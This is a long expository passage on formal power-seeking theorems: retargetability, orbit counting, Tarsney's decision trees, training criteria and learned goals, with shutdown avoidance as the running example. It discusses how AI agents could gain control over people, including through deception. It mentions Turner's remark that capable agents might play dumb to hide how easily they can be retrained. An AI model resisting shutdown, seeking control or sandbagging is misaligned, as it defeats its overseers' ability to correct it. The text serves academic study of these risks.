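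The satisficer differs from the other rules. With a threshold of 3, the options worth 10 and 5 are both acceptable. If the ghost has either of these utilities, the player chooses at random between the ghost and one fruit, so A and B tie. If the ghost has utility 0, only the fruits are acceptable and the player survives. So two versions strictly favour B, four tie, and none favours A.

Turner and Tadepalli write in the caption to their table of these choices that two thirds of the versions strictly favour B under each rule shown, but the table's entries show that the share for the satisficer is one third. This error doesn't affect the proposition, which requires only that at least twice as many versions strictly favour B as strictly favour A. For the satisficer, two versions strictly favour B and none strictly favour A.

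How many versions strictly favour B depends heavily on the threshold:

| Threshold | Acceptable utilities | Favour B | Tie | Favour A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 10, 5, 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 10, 5 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 7 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 11 | none | 0 | 6 | 0 |

In the last row, the paper's definition assigns both sets a probability of 0 because no option is good enough. The inequality still holds, although no version favours B. An orbit-level tendency towards B can therefore exist even if the agent never picks anything from B.

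For every rule except quantilizing, the proposition also covers parameters that are probability distributions over utility functions. This is useful when a designer is unsure which utility function the agent will end up with. For example, the utility function might be 10, 5, 0 with probability 0.9 and 0, 5, 10 with probability 0.1. A maximizer then dies with probability 0.9. Swapping the ghost and the cherry in both utility functions gives 5, 10, 0 and 5, 0, 10, and the maximizer survives for certain. Such a distribution also has an orbit, and the same counting applies to it. Most of the proof consists of checking that the averages involved are well defined.

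### Mixtures of rules

Turner and Tadepalli show that the tendency persists when an agent mixes such rules, for example by tossing a coin to decide whether to satisfice or make a Boltzmann choice. If several rules are invariant under joint permutation and monotone, so is any combination of them that increases whenever one of its components does. These combinations include weighted averages, but also a score that multiplies the Boltzmann probability of a set by its satisficing probability and adds 1 if the set contains an optimal option.

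Invariance is essential here because a mixture of retargetable rules need not be retargetable. The player described earlier dies for certain when the ghost has the highest utility and otherwise survives with probability 0.51. A second player dies for certain when the ghost has the *lowest* utility and otherwise survives with probability 0.51. Over the six versions of the utilities 10, 5 and 0, each player is 2-fold retargetable from A to B. If a coin toss decides which player chooses, the probability of death is (1 + 0.49)/2 = 0.745 when the ghost's utility is highest or lowest, and 0.49 when it is in the middle. Four versions then favour A and only two favour B. Neither player is EU-determined, because both treat the ghost differently from the fruits.

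### Can a rule based on expected utility escape?

Turner concluded that no scheme based only on expected utility avoids the tendency. Theorem A.13 supports this as far as the choice of rule goes, because it doesn't assume that the agent is rational or picks at random among acceptable plans. But the theorem also requires the options to meet certain conditions, and when they don't, even an ordinary maximizer can avoid the tendency.

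Turner himself gave an example in which B has more options than A but contains no copy of it. Let A contain certain death, (1, 0, 0), and let B contain the two gambles (0, 0.3, 0.7) and (0, 0.7, 0.3). No relabelling turns a certain outcome into a gamble. For a maximizer with utilities 10, 9 and 0, the six versions work out as follows:

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Expected utility in A | Best expected utility in B | Choice |
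|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0 | 10 | 6.3 | A |
| 10 | 0 | 9 | 10 | 6.3 | A |
| 9 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 7 | A |
| 9 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 7 | A |
| 0 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 9.7 | B |
| 0 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 9.7 | B |

The maximizer picks the single option in A in four of the six versions. Adding a thousand gambles to B with cherry probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7 would not change this, because none of them would beat the better of the two original gambles in any version. The preference for A depends on the utilities. With utilities 10, 5 and 0, the best gamble's expected utility of 7 exceeds the ghost's 5 in the middle two rows, so the maximizer picks from B in four of the six versions.

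This matters less when the options are closer to being copies. If B's gambles were (0, 0.99, 0.01) and (0, 0.01, 0.99), a maximizer with utilities 10, 9 and 0 would again pick from B in four versions, since 9.9 beats 9. The majority for B would fail only for utility functions whose two highest values are nearly equal, such as 10, 9.95 and 0. The theorem still would not apply, because an orbit-level tendency has to hold in every orbit. Turner thinks it is fine to speak loosely of "larger" sets in informal reasoning if one remembers that the formal result may need more.

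The condition on the choice set can fail even when B contains a copy of A. Suppose A contains one gamble, an even chance of the ghost or the apple, and B contains one gamble, an even chance of the cherry or the apple. The ghost–cherry swap turns each gamble into the other. If these are the only options, a maximizer picks each in three versions out of six. Now suppose there is also a third option, in neither A nor B, which gives the cherry for certain. The swap would turn it into the ghost for certain, which is not available, so the swap no longer preserves the choice set.

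With utilities 10, 4 and 0, the maximizer now picks A's gamble in three versions, B's gamble in one and the certain cherry in two. It picks the certain cherry exactly when the cherry has the highest utility, and in those versions it would otherwise have picked B's gamble. No option replaces A's gamble in the same way. If the certain cherry were counted as part of B, the maximizer would again pick A and B in three versions each, so the result also depends on how an analyst groups the options.

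### Rules that distinguish outcomes by name

Some rules do not satisfy the definition because they use information other than expected utility. A quantilizer with a non-uniform base distribution, for example, also depends on the base probability of each option. Suppose the base gives the ghost a probability of 0.8 and each of the two fruits 0.1, and the player draws from the top half by utility (q = 1/2). When the ghost has the highest utility, it fills the top half and the player dies. When the ghost ranks second, the better fruit takes up 0.1 of the 0.5, and the player dies with probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. When the ghost ranks last, the fruits take up 0.2, and the player dies with probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The rule therefore favours A, the ghost, under all six orderings of the utilities.

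Taylor's proposal is usually understood to use such a base, for example a distribution of actions that humans might take. We can therefore infer little from the proposition's uniform case about quantilizers as people intend to use them. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that the tendency persists whenever every option in B has at least as high a base probability as any option in A. If the base favours the options in A, as in the example, neither the theorem nor the conjecture applies.

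A base distribution that makes harmful plans rare may not be enough to make a quantilizer safe. If most of its probability lies on doing nothing useful, the operators will probably rerun the quantilizer until it does something useful. The risk then depends on how much of the *useful* behaviour in the base is harmful, and that share could be large even if harmful plans are rare overall.

Some rules that use information beyond expected utility still have the tendency. A cautious agent might rank lotteries by their worst possible utility, or by expected utility minus a penalty for variance. Such a rule is not EU-determined, but it is invariant under joint permutation, since relabelling the outcomes and utilities together changes neither the worst case nor the variance. The same proof of the tendency therefore applies. A rule that is not EU-determined can avoid the tendency only if it treats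 some outcomes differently because of what they are.

For instance, an agent could use its utility function only to decide which plans are good enough, then choose among those by a separate safety criterion. Suppose the player is again a satisficer with a threshold of 3, and the criterion prefers A. He now picks the ghost whenever it is acceptable, which happens in four of the six versions, so most versions lead to A.

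A designer could instead build the safety criterion into the utility function, for example by always assigning a very low utility to certain outcomes in B. The rule could then be EU-determined, but the theorem also counts permuted versions of the utility function in which those outcomes score well, and the designer would never use these. Turner considers this approach risky because designers would have to know in advance what their objectives will lead to, and he sees the lack of such knowledge as a large part of the alignment problem.

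## From larger sets of outcomes to power-seeking

In the Pac-Man example, the player reaches the outcomes in B by staying alive, so a tendency towards B is a tendency to survive. But the counting theorem applies to any two sets that meet its conditions. If A contained only the apple and B contained the ghost and the cherry, a maximizer would tend towards B just as strongly. A claim about power also needs a definition of power and a reason to think that gaining power leads to the larger set.

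### Power as average optimal value

Turner and colleagues start from a common philosophical view on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. In a Markov decision process, reward functions stand in for goals. The *optimal value* V*(s, γ) of a state s under a reward function R is the most reward that any policy can be expected to collect from s onwards, where reward that arrives t steps later counts for γᵗ as much. The *discount rate* γ is a number between 0 and 1. Power is an adjusted average of this value over a probability distribution D of reward functions:

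POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where E stands for the average over D. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't influence. The factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. A dead player stays in one state forever, and his power is the average reward of that state, 1/2. A player at a junction with a cherry on one side and an apple on the other can go to whichever has the higher reward and stay there. His power is the average value of the higher reward, which is 2/3. With 99 final states to choose from, it would be 0.99. Once he has eaten the cherry, he is stuck in one state, and his power falls to 1/2, the same as if the ghost had killed him. In this model, surviving gives the player more power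 only while he still has options.

An action seeks more power than another if the states it leads to have, on average, at least as much power. A state's power depends on what the best policy could achieve from it, regardless of what the agent does there, so a player who picks fruit at random has as much power at the junction as a maximizer.

The definition also depends on the distribution D. If D puts all its weight on a reward function that assigns 1 to being dead and 0 to everything else, death has the highest possible power. Turner and colleagues therefore ask whether one state has more power than another under most distributions in the orbit of D, the set of its permuted versions.

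### Copies of shutdown inside survival

To apply the copying argument to policies, Turner and colleagues describe each policy by its *state-visit distribution*, the discounted time the agent spends in each state. Suppose γ is 1/2 and the player starts at a fork. If he goes left, he meets the ghost on the next step, so his visit distribution is 1 for the fork and 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 for the ghost. If he goes right, he spends one step at the junction before reaching a fruit, so the distribution is 1 for the fork, 1/2 for the junction and 1/2 for the fruit. The policy's value is the sum of these entries, each multiplied by the state's reward. A visit distribution thus plays the same role as an outcome lottery, with the reward function as the utility function.

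No relabelling of states turns the left-hand distribution into a right-hand one, because the first has two non-zero entries and the second has three. The extra step at the junction can even reverse the majority. Of the 20 ways to assign the rewards 10, 10, 10, 9 and 0 to the five states, dying is strictly better in 9 and surviving in 7, with 4 ties, although survival offers twice as many final states.

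Turner and colleagues prove a result that covers every discount rate, but it requires exact copies of whole visit distributions, which they acknowledge few environments have. Their main theorem covers the case γ = 1, where the agent maximizes its average reward per step over an endless future, so what happens on the way makes no difference. Each policy has a *recurrent state distribution*, the share of time it spends in each state in the long run. The player can spend all of his time with the ghost, all of it with the cherry, or all of it with the apple. The earlier swaps work again, and of the same 20 assignments, 8 favour survival, 2 favour death and 10 are ties.

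Theorem 6.13 of the 2021 paper generalizes this. Let A and B be sets of recurrent state distributions that the agent can bring about from its current state. Suppose B contains a copy of A, and the agent's other options involve none of the states that appear in A or B. (Options that are never uniquely best under any reward function can be ignored.) Then, in every orbit, at least as many reward functions make B optimal and A not as make A optimal and B not. The condition on the other options serves the same purpose as the requirement on the choice set in the theorem about expected utility.

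It follows that such agents tend not to *end up* in any given state where they could stay forever, if there is another such state. For most states this is a weak conclusion. A robot that could idle in the centre of a room will tend not to stay there, but it may well cross that spot on its way somewhere else. But an agent cannot pass through shutdown, so one that ends up anywhere else must have avoided shutdown altogether.

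A companion result about power says that, at γ = 1, if the recurrent state distributions available from one state include a copy of those available from another, the first state has at least as much power under most permuted versions of any bounded distribution. When an agent chooses between two actions that lead to separate sets of long-run possibilities, and one set contains a copy of the other, the action that leads to the larger set tends to be optimal and to seek power. Turner and colleagues think such choices are fairly common in environments with irreversible actions.

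Away from these forks, the two tendencies can diverge. The 2021 paper includes an environment in which seeking power is a detour under most reward functions. Power is an average over reward functions, so a few that make a state extremely valuable can raise its power a lot, whereas the orbit count weights every reward function equally. Turner pointed out that this rules out a general theorem that agents seek the future states with the most power. Some powerful states are too far out of the way, and where an optimal policy leads depends on the starting state.

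### Many copies

The 2021 theorem guarantees only that B does at least as well as A. Turner and Tadepalli strengthen it in Theorem D.11. If B contains n copies of A and the other conditions hold, the tendency has strength n. By one of their corollaries, which is easier to apply, an agent that could stay forever in any of k states or any of n·k others tends, with strength n, to avoid ending up in the first k.

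For example, Turner and colleagues use a small environment with four states where the agent can stay forever, one of which is a dead end. The original theorem implied that avoiding the dead end is optimal for at least half of every reward function's orbit. There are three alternatives to the dead end, so n is 3, which raises this lower bound to three quarters. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that in the full Pac-Man game, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it optimal to die immediately.

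In one of Turner's toy examples, n was 10¹⁸². Numbers this large arise easily when each outcome is a whole history of what happened. If an agent makes 605 yes-or-no choices in a row, there are more than 10¹⁸² possible histories, and shutting it down before the first choice leaves only one.

Large values of n do not make the optimality assumption more realistic. In May 2023, Turner added a warning to his post *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*. He still considered its narrow technical claims correct, but thought them practically irrelevant to alignment because real policies are not optimal and reward functions are not goals. The 2022 theorems on retargetability do not assume optimality. However, they concern which set of outcomes a procedure chooses, and Turner and Tadepalli connect this to power mostly by arguing informally that powerful states are generally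 those from which an agent can reach many others, so the larger set will often be the one that requires power.

### Retargeting actions or outcomes

Whether the larger set requires power also depends on what the targeting parameter assigns values to. Turner and Tadepalli show this with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player can move up, down, left or right, or jump. Suppose every action except "down" would kill the player.

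The first procedure assigns a reward to each *action* and takes the action with the highest reward. Let A contain "down" and B the other four actions. The same kind of swaps as in the Pac-Man example show that the procedure is 4-fold retargetable from A to B. If the five rewards are all different, the player dies in four fifths of their arrangements.

Another procedure assigns a reward to each *final outcome* and takes the action that leads to the best one. Suppose the four fatal actions all lead to the same "game over" screen, while "down" lets the player reach any of 1,000 other final screens. If the 1,001 screens all have different rewards, "game over" has the highest in one of every 1,001 ways to assign them, and in all the others the player goes down and survives.

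The counting theorem applies to both procedures, but the larger set is fatal for the first and safe for the second. The same difference appears when the choice is random. A player who presses a random button dies four times out of five, while one who picks a random final screen and then works out how to reach it almost always survives. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a random destination.

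Retargetability alone is therefore not enough to predict that a system will seek power. The outcomes over which it is retargetable must also be far enough in the future for survival or resources to affect which ones it can reach. Turner and Tadepalli consider their results less worrying when a system is retargetable over actions. They add that this kind of retargetability is also less useful in practice, since people generally want AI systems to achieve particular results.

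### Tarsney's decision trees

Both the 2021 theorem and its 2022 extension assume a Markov decision process with rewards for states. Some philosophers, including Thorstad in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, doubt that such theorems do much to support fears of catastrophe. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) tries to defend, with fewer assumptions about goals and environments, one premise of those fears, that most final goals make power worth pursuing.

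Tarsney models an agent's situation as a finite decision tree. The agent chooses the branch at some points, chance determines it at others, and every path ends in one of at least three outcomes. At each position in the tree, the agent has a set of available lotteries over outcomes, one for each strategy it could follow from there. Strategies can be randomized, so the agent can also mix any two available lotteries.

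Tarsney represents ignorance about the agent's goals by drawing its utility function at random from a distribution that meets three conditions. The distribution is *symmetric*, so all permuted versions of a utility function are equally likely. It is *regular*, so it rules out no region of possible utility functions. It also gives probability zero to utility functions that value all outcomes equally. A *random agent* maximizes the expected value of a utility function drawn this way and breaks ties at random.

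Tarsney then defines four ways in which one position, t, can give an agent more power than another, t′. For each, he proves how a random agent behaves when it has to choose between the two:

| Kind of power | Condition | Random agent's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | t offers every lottery that t′ offers, and others | more likely to be t |
| Interiority | t extends the lotteries of t′ in every direction | almost certain to be t |
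| Permuted inclusion | inclusion holds after some relabelling of the outcomes at t′ | at least as likely to be t |
| Permuted interiority | interiority holds after some relabelling of the outcomes at t′ | more likely to be t |

Permuted inclusion closely resembles containing a copy. Because the agent chooses between only two positions, the relabelling cannot affect any other options. The result is weaker than for plain inclusion because the additional lotteries may be useless to anyone who would otherwise have chosen t′. In Tarsney's example, one branch leads to three outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The other offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6), which are a relabelled version of the first branch and an extra option. But an agent takes the first branch if it prefers the first outcome to the second, and the second branch if it has the opposite preference,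 so the two branches are equally likely.

Survival roughly fits the inclusion condition. A destroyed agent is left with a single lottery, and if it could have had the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, survival offers that lottery and others. An agent that gains information without giving anything up can ignore it, so it loses no options. Money and computing power come closer to interiority, but only if one assumes that they help with every possible goal.

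One might object that such results are true by definition. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has argued that if "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without cost, then power is obviously worth having, but the claim is no longer interesting. Tarsney replies that his results also bear on what agents will give up for power. If t has more power than t′ in the sense of interiority, every random agent will accept some small risk of a bad outcome for the chance to reach t. He concedes that the first two conditions are very demanding. Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so neither option's possibilities include all of the other's.

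Tarsney proves that no broader measure of power can rank *all* positions and still predict what random agents choose. In the four-outcome version of his counterexample, the first position lets the agent eliminate one outcome, leaving the other three with probability 1/3 each. The second lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the others with 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please, with utility 0 for one outcome and 1 for the rest, gets an expected utility of 1 from the first position and at most 5/6 from the second. An agent that is hard to please, with utility 1 for one outcome and 0 for the rest, gets 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. Symmetric and regular distributions can come arbitrarily close to producing only easy-to-please agents or only hard-to-please ones, so any ranking of the two positions will make the wrong prediction for some distributions.

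Turner and colleagues' definition assigns a number to every state, so it ranks all states for a fixed distribution. The counterexample shows that this ranking can reverse when the distribution changes, even if both distributions treat all outcomes alike. Predicting which kind of power an agent is likely to want would therefore require some knowledge of the process that gave it its goals.

Tarsney thinks an agent's behavior is easier to predict when it has a good chance of *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximizer can do better than absolute power. Near-absolute power is almost as good, because small changes in the available lotteries make only small differences to expected utility. It would tempt most such agents unless they had to give up too much to get it or already had excellent prospects. But if future AI systems live in a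 world where many agents check each other, as people mostly do now, seeking power may be risky and may rule out things they want, and the convergence results would then predict much less.

Tarsney drops the Markov decision process, the assumption that utility is a sum of rewards over time, and most restrictions on the environment. He keeps expected-utility maximization, although he doubts the usual arguments that capable agents must be maximizers. He also assumes the agent is certain that its utilities won't change and that it will keep maximizing. Turner and Tadepalli relaxed the assumption of optimality instead, so neither generalization includes the other. Some of Tarsney's results also cover minimizers, because minimizing a utility function u is the same as maximizing 1 − u, which is random in his sense whenever u is. But an agent that tosses a coin at every fork is no more likely to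 choose the branch with more power than the other.

### Deception and control over people

Shutdown fits the copying condition well because it leaves an agent with a single state. A reader told Turner that it was less clear whether deceiving or controlling people fits the condition too. He replied that it is unnatural to look for deception in the structure of a Markov decision process, and suggested thinking of the world as a network of variables that affect each other. An AI system in sole control could set many of these variables independently, such as what happens in the asteroid belt and what happens around Alpha Centauri. A system that has to work with or under other agents has less freedom. Turner thought one could probably map the low-control possibilities into the high-control ones several times over, and that one could make this precise, but he did not do so.

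A small example shows what he may have had in mind. Suppose the world consists of ten yes-or-no variables, and other people set seven of them in ways the system can foresee. The system can then bring about 8 outcomes by setting the other three. If it controlled all ten, it could bring about 1,024. The 1,016 additional outcomes contain 127 copies of the original set of 8.

This works only if the system can predict how the other people will set their seven variables. Otherwise, each of its 8 choices is a gamble, and no relabelling turns a gamble into a certain outcome. Tarsney's inclusion condition can still hold in that case, because a system with full control could set the seven variables at random and reproduce whatever gamble it faced before. However, this assumes that the system's utility function depends only on the final values. If the function also distinguishes between a result that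 people chose and the same result imposed on them, taking control removes some of the original options.

Turner described deception as one possible way to gain control. Even if control is useful, it does not follow that deception is a good way to get it. People who catch a system lying may restrict it further, when they might have given an honest system more control.

Gaining power does not always mean taking it from someone else, either. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that they would accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested. By his definition, each friend has absolute power over the pizza. He expects power to be at least partly competitive when agents want different things and refuse to defer, but leaves a proof to future work. Turner and colleagues similarly conjectured that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense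 when future rewards are given enough weight, but they did not yet formally understand when or why seeking power would disempower others.

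## Training processes as retargetable procedures

One can calculate what a maximizer or a satisficer picks for each utility function, but rarely what policy a reinforcement learning run will produce. For reinforcement learning, Turner and Tadepalli treat the whole training run as the decision procedure, with the reward function as the targeting parameter and the policy as the output.

Two training runs with the same reward function can produce different policies, because chance affects the network's initial weights and the actions the agent tries. A training process therefore maps each reward function to a probability distribution over policies. Each policy leads to each outcome with some probability, and averaging over the policies gives p(X | θ), the probability that training with reward function θ produces an agent that ends up in X. The earlier definitions apply to this p.

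The paper treats retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the trained policy. Retargetability depends on whether training with another reward function would have produced a different agent, so a training process can be retargetable even if the finished agent cannot be redirected.

### The training criterion

Turner had stated a condition for training processes before the 2022 paper appeared. Suppose B contains n copies of A through the permutations φ₁, …, φₙ, and let U be a set of reward functions that contains every permuted version of its members. The condition is that, for every u in U and every i,

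p(A | u) ≤ p(φᵢ·A | φᵢ·u).

In words, if training with u produces agents that end up in A with some probability, training with the permuted reward function must produce agents that end up in the matching copy of A with at least that probability. One of Turner's examples is a simulated robot that learns to run right because its reward is its x-coordinate. If the engineers reward its y-coordinate instead, training should be at least as likely to make it run in the new direction.

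The inequality allows outcomes in B to be easier to learn than those in A, but not harder. This condition is hard to meet if B contains the outcomes that require power, since these often take longer and more complicated sequences of actions.

This condition is enough when n = 1. The earlier proof for rules that are invariant under joint permutation still works with these inequalities in place of its equalities, so the permutation turns every reward function that favours A into one that favours B.

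Turner claimed a tendency of strength n for every n, but for n > 1 the inequality is not quite enough to prove it. Take the six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to the ghost, the cherry and the apple, in that order. Suppose that at (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 2), training has a 1/2 chance of producing an agent that goes to the ghost, and otherwise produces one that rolls a die to pick among all three outcomes. The die roll is a separate lottery, in neither A nor B. At the other three settings, training produces a cherry-eater or an apple-eater with equal probability. The inequality holds for both swaps at every setting, yet three settings favour A and three favour B. The lemma in the 2022 paper excludes such cases by also restricting how a swap involving one fruit can affect the other fruit's probability.

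Turner pointed out that researchers could test the criterion in simulated environments by training agents on a variety of reward functions. If training could not easily redirect agents from one reasonable objective to another, retargetability would not explain any convergent behaviour they showed. He added that sufficiently capable agents might play dumb and hide how easily training can redirect them, so that people would be more willing to deploy them.

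### A bandit with five arms

In a *bandit problem*, an agent repeatedly chooses among several "arms", like the levers of slot machines, and receives a reward each time. Turner and Tadepalli analyse a bandit with five arms, in which each arm's reward is fixed. The set A contains the first arm, and B contains the other four.

The training algorithm keeps an estimate of each arm's reward. On each of 100 trials, it picks the arm with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise picks one of the other four at random. It then replaces that arm's estimate with the reward it just received. After training, the agent always picks the arm with the highest estimate. For simplicity, suppose the estimates start out equal and lower than any reward.

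If the algorithm ever tries the best arm, it learns that arm's reward and chooses it from then on. It has a chance of at least ε/4 of trying the arm on each trial, so it learns to pick the best arm with probability at least

1 − (1 − ε/4)¹⁰⁰.

For ε = 0.1, this is about 0.92.

A reward function can favour the first arm only if that arm has the highest reward. Swapping its reward with that of any other arm makes the other arm the best, and training will probably find it. The four possible swaps produce different reward functions because each gives the highest reward to a different arm. The training process is therefore 4-fold retargetable, and by the counting theorem at least four times as many versions of each reward function favour B as favour A.

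The same conclusion holds when training works badly. With ε = 0.01, the algorithm finds the best arm only about 38 per cent of the time. Even if the first arm is the best, the agent probably chooses one of the other four, so training favours B under every reward function. The algorithm treats all the arms alike, which makes it invariant under joint permutation however little it learns. Turner had used a similar symmetry argument in an earlier example with three actions.

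Turner and Tadepalli allow any starting estimates, but the symmetry depends on all arms starting with equal estimates. If the first arm's estimate starts higher than the others' and ε is tiny, the algorithm will usually try the first arm, get a reward above the other arms' estimates, and keep choosing it. The process then behaves much like the stubborn chooser.

Few training algorithms are this easy to analyse. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that if a procedure approaches another procedure that has an orbit-level tendency as it runs longer, it will usually have that tendency after some finite time. If they are right, researchers could draw conclusions about long training runs from their theoretical limit. The conjecture needs a condition to exclude ties. For instance, if the limiting procedure is indifferent between A and B at every setting, a procedure could approach it while always slightly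 favouring A.

### Leaving the first room in Montezuma's Revenge

The bandit is retargetable over actions, which is less worrying than retargetability over outcomes. To study outcomes, Turner and Tadepalli return to Montezuma's Revenge and consider whether the agent leaves the first room within 1,000 steps when its reward depends only on the final screen.

A planner that could reach any available final screen would tend to leave, since far more combinations of rooms, points and items are available outside. An agent could also leave, come back, and finish on a screen it could have reached without leaving. Turner and Tadepalli show that the probability of leaving is therefore at least as high as the probability of ending on a screen that requires leaving.

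A reinforcement learning algorithm must discover these screens by trial and error. For such algorithms, the paper uses a simpler reward function, which gives a fixed value to each of four items (keys, swords, torches and amulets) and adds up the values of those the agent holds at the end. The targeting parameter consists of these four values.

The first room contains a key, and an agent has to leave the room to get a sword. Suppose the key is worth 5 and the sword 2, and training produces agents that stay in the room and keep the key. If the values are swapped and the algorithm can explore far enough to find the sword, training produces agents that leave to get it. This one swap is enough to make the algorithm simply retargetable away from the first room.

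However, the paper also lists holding both a key and a sword among the possible endings. If both items have positive values, holding both is always better than holding the key alone, so an algorithm that reliably found the best ending would leave under every setting. The swap is needed only if agents can finish with either item but not both, or if training can find each item but not the combination.

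Such a swap cannot redirect DQN, a 2015 algorithm for playing Atari games. DQN scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge in a published evaluation, and Turner and Tadepalli infer that it never picked up the first key. Because the reward depends only on items, such an agent receives zero reward throughout training. Raising the value of a sword from 2 to 2,000 does not change what it learns, and it stays in the first room.

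This conclusion applies only to rewards for items. A designer could also reward the agent for moving towards the key, and DQN might then learn to pick it up and leave. Turner noted that an algorithm needing less of this guidance will satisfy the training criterion for a larger set of reward functions.

Go-Explore, an algorithm published in 2021, explores much better than the 2015 algorithm and records how to return to places it has found. Turner and Tadepalli think it is probably retargetable across many final inventories. Their analysis of both algorithms is semi-formal, and they did not train either one on permuted rewards.

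The paper speculates that more impressive algorithms will tend to be more retargetable, because people want algorithms that can learn many tasks. For example, almost any algorithm can learn to stay put if the starting state is the only one with a reward. If one swaps that reward with the reward for finishing the game, only an algorithm that explores very well can learn the new task. But skill at a single task does not guarantee this flexibility, as the example of Stockfish and the pawns suggests.

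In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli wrote that training an agent to complete a task was "presently" not dangerous. They thought that reward-optimal policies already tended to preserve themselves, but that agents could not yet learn action sequences complicated enough to stay switched on against their designers' wishes.

### How reward shapes a network

An agent that learns to fetch swords because they earn reward does not necessarily have reward as its goal. Turner developed this objection in his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), and it also applies to his earlier work.

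Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognizing and grabbing rubbish. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has no obvious reason to seize the button, because its training strengthened computations about rubbish rather than the button. Turner concludes that agents trained with deep reinforcement learning will probably not value reward above all else. He also argues that a reward function is best understood as a schedule for changing the network, not as a ranking of outcomes.

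Turner responds to the common reply that training selects agents that get a lot of reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for whatever goes along with reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red one around, training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that have fitness as their goal.

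In 2023, Turner added that the essay is about *model-free policy gradient* methods, which use reward to adjust a policy directly, without a model of the environment. Other algorithms are more closely tied to reward. *Value iteration*, for example, repeatedly passes the value of rewarding states back to the states that lead to them, and provably reaches an optimal policy under certain conditions. Meeting those conditions requires trying every action at least once, which does little harm in the bandit. But Turner argues that such proofs have little relevance to agents in the real world, because an agent that explored this thoroughly would quickly destroy itself.

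In the comments under *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), a reader objected that tree search maximizes reward directly. The reader expected AI systems to become more like AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go by combining tree search with a network that learns from the search results. Turner agreed with several of the reader's points, so Turner's argument applies less strongly to agents that plan explicitly for reward.

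The training criterion can hold even if reward never becomes the agent's goal, because it concerns only how changing the reward function changes the agent's behaviour. Rewarding swords instead of keys strengthens different habits, which may be enough to redirect the agent. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different rewards would also give highly capable agents different internal goals, just as changing a person's reward circuitry would presumably change their priorities.

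The objection is more serious for situations that never come up in training. Suppose an agent never encounters a shutdown switch or a chance to take over a factory while it trains. Swapping the rewards for shutdown and takeover changes nothing the agent experiences, so training produces the same distribution of policies. If these policies accept shutdown, the swap cannot redirect them, for the same reason that changing the value of a sword cannot redirect DQN. Counting reward functions is then little help in predicting how the agent will behave when it first encounters the switch.

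### Turner's exchange with Richard Ngo

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, had raised a related objection in a long exchange with Turner about the earlier theorems on optimal policies. Ngo thought it was misguided to study optimal policies at all. He thought an optimal policy in a realistic environment was more like a cheat sheet than a skill. An optimal policy for a human, he said, might involve being born with unlimited knowledge, and we can learn nothing from this about how people behave.

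Turner replied that one should understand the ideal case first and then consider which real-world features to add, as a physicist might start with a simplified model. He also argued that the theorems can matter even for agents that aren't optimal, since people can see that most goals are easier to achieve if one avoids being shut down, and an AI system smarter than people should see it too.

Ngo had two further objections. The first was that instrumental convergence concerns how an agent pursues its learned goals after training, not how it increases its reward during training. The second was that the goals a network might learn are very different from the set of all reward functions. For example, training might be good at producing agents that follow rules and bad at producing agents that plan for consequences. Most reward functions would then lead to agents that do well in training without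 seeking power.

Turner accepted at the time that the difference between goals and reward functions was important, but still defended the study of optimal policies. He later wrote that Ngo had been right about optimal policies and that he had made a serious error by not listening to him. He still thought the theorems were interesting as results about the utility functions an agent uses internally when it plans, but not as results about optimal policies for a reward function.

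This concession changes the targeting parameter. Engineers can write down a reward function and permute it, but they don't directly choose a network's internal utility function, and the network may not have one. Applying the theorems to a trained agent would require knowing which goals training is likely to produce.

### Counting the goals that fit the training data

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar of DeepMind tried to count learned goals instead of training rewards. They assume that an agent learns a goal during training and represent that goal as a reward function, which may differ from the one the engineers used. The *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal.

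One example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent gets a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin is always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit the agent's behaviour. When researchers moved the coin in one experiment, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then imagine that the trained agent enters a new situation, from which it can reach only states it never visited in training. One action shuts it down, and the others keep it running. The agent receives the shutdown state's reward only once, but it can return to some other states repeatedly. All rewards are zero or higher.

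Suppose the learned goal makes shutdown optimal, and consider a state the agent could visit repeatedly. Let V be the expected number of visits, with a visit t steps after the first step counting for γᵗ as much. If the agent can get there in one step and stay, V is

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ),

which is 10 for γ = 0.9. As long as V is greater than 1, the shutdown state must have the higher reward of the two, since otherwise the agent would do better to go to the other state. Swapping the two rewards gives the higher one to the state that the agent can visit repeatedly, and shutdown is no longer optimal.

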